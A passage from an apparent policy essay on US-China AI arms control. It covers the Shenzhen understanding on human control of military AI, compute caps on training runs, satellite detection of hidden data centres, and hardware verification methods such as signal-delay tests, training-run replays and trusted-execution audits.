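The Shenzhen understanding is far broader but less specific. It did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The public account of it comes from Bessent, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. Bessent gave two versions, one about "any military decisions" and another about "major" operations. Under the second, a commander could approve an attack and then let a thousand drones choose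 their targets all day, with no human involved in any particular strike.

China's narrow definition of an autonomous weapon widens the gap. Breaking Defense notes that this definition lets China support a ban that excludes most of the autonomous systems armed forces might want. China also abstained when a UN resolution on such weapons passed by 164 votes to 5.

McGuire wrote before the Shenzhen meeting that nuclear weapons were probably the only military capability for which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. The new understanding may be consistent with that view, since keeping a human involved in a major operation leaves room for AI in almost every part of it. A stricter promise would also be more tempting to break than one about nuclear weapons, because in air defence or a drone battle, waiting for a person to decide could mean losing.

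RealClearWire (2026) published a call to put the nuclear pledge in writing and verify it as rigorously as the superpowers once counted warheads. The pledge would be easy to write down but much harder to verify. An inspector can count warheads, but would need access to a country's most secret command systems to see what role a person plays in them, and engineers could change the software after the inspector left. CNAS (2026) recommends a more realistic next step, which is to move talks about AI in nuclear operations to the working level. Officers could then describe which decisions a person makes, at what point, and how that person can stop the system.

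### What a binding limit would need

A binding limit needs a quantity that both sides can measure, a way to check it and a response to cheating. Danger is hard to measure, so most proposals limit computing power instead. The number of operations in a training run roughly indicates how capable the model may become. Large runs also need chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders may be able to detect.

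Computing power is an imperfect measure of a model's capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several ways around a limit on training compute. A developer could improve an existing model with a little extra training, train a new model on a stronger one's outputs, or let a model use more computing power when answering questions. Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so a fixed limit becomes weaker every year.

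The level of the limit decides how long a hidden site would need to break it. The time is

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *r* × *u*),

where *C* is the number of operations in the run, *N* the number of chips, *r* the top speed of each chip and *u* the share of that speed achieved in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common unit for comparing AI chips, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The table assumes that a developer achieves 40% of this.

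| Limit on a training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |

Satellites can find the larger data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that outsiders can mostly detect one with 10,000 H100s or equivalent, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would need months to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations, which would give inspectors time to look for it. If the limit were 10²⁴, a site of 1,000 chips, which satellites could easily miss, would reach it in only a month.

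The figure of 10,000 could be too high or too low. It rests on one public analysis, in which a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a government might succeed in hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They cite Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners but located sites containing only 15% of the total.

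Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify a response to cheating, which may be the hardest part of an agreement to design. There is no court that both Washington and Beijing would trust to decide a case. The agreement could instead set out steps in advance: a request for an explanation, an inspection within days, and freedom for the other side to resume development if the first two fail. The response has to come before the forbidden training run ends, because once a model exists, nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted.

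### How to check computing use

Checking a limit involves tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure that declared chips are used only as their owners say. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for these tasks and found that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. The table lists some of the 20.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Which chips are present | Usable now |
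| Monitoring of power use | That a large cluster is running | Usable now as a rough check |
| Signal-delay test | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Replay of parts of a training run | Whether the developer trained the model as declared | Needs research |
| Meter built into the chip | How many operations it has performed | Needs research |
| Cryptographic approval by several governments | That all of them agreed to a run | Speculative |

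A signal-delay test measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a server in a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick response proves the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

In a replay, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector picks some of these intervals at random and repeats them on computers that both sides trust. If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*. With 5% of the intervals false, checking 60 gives a 95% chance. The inspector therefore needs to repeat only a small part of a long run if the test is reliable, but no version of the test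 is yet both provably secure and efficient.

A replay also cannot show what else the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record evidence of all data entering and leaving a cluster, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. Inspectors could then compare the traffic with the declared work. The method does not detect undeclared computers, so inspectors would also need satellites, chip records and informants.

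### How a verifiable audit would work

A verifiable audit lets an outsider check that a reported test result is accurate without taking the developer's word for it. One design uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that even its owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter:

1. The developer gives the auditor a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.
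2. The sealed area loads the model, confirms that it matches the hash and runs the agreed test.
3. The chip signs the result with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The foreign auditor checks the signature and the hash without seeing the weights.

A Chinese laboratory could use this to prove a test result to CAISI without handing over a closed model. It would also help with the request for Claude Mythos, since an American company could prove that it had run a Chinese test without giving anyone in China access to the model. The auditor would still need evidence that the company's customers were using the tested version.

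The technology is not ready for this at full scale. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has such a sealed area, but that existing systems could not yet protect work spread over many chips. Training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into an earlier Intel design. The harder political problem is the signature, because Chinese auditors would have to trust a key made by an American company, and American auditors might have to trust one from Huawei.

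### Why build the tools before agreeing a limit

Rivals could develop these verification methods together years before deciding whether to accept a limit. Bucknall and colleagues rate verification research among the safer subjects for cooperation. They argue that joint development would give each side more confidence in the result and help the tools work with both countries' hardware. If American engineers designed a chip meter alone, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that it contained a backdoor.

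The timetable is another reason to begin early. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to track them from a handful of factories.

Export enforcement could provide some practice with verification sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using the checks needed for export controls, including signal-delay tests, as a trial for later international agreements. This would yield useful engineering data, but China is unlikely to trust a tool that the United States introduced to enforce restrictions on it. Export enforcement and international agreements need separate institutions, and probably separate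 equipment.

Concerns about sovereignty also make some tools more acceptable than others. Ansari expects many states to reject a remote off-switch, since whoever controls it could disable another country's computers in a dispute. A meter or traffic recorder that reveals tampering is easier to accept. Ansari compares this standard to that of nuclear inspectors, who need to know if someone has tampered with their equipment but do not need to make tampering impossible.

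A first project could use a small cluster of older chips in a third country. The two sides would take turns running a declared job and trying to hide a second one while the other side looked for it, and both would publish how often they succeeded. McGuire thinks any agreement made now would be impossible to verify. That is a reason to run such trials, because McGuire's strategy also ends in an agreement that someone will have to verify.
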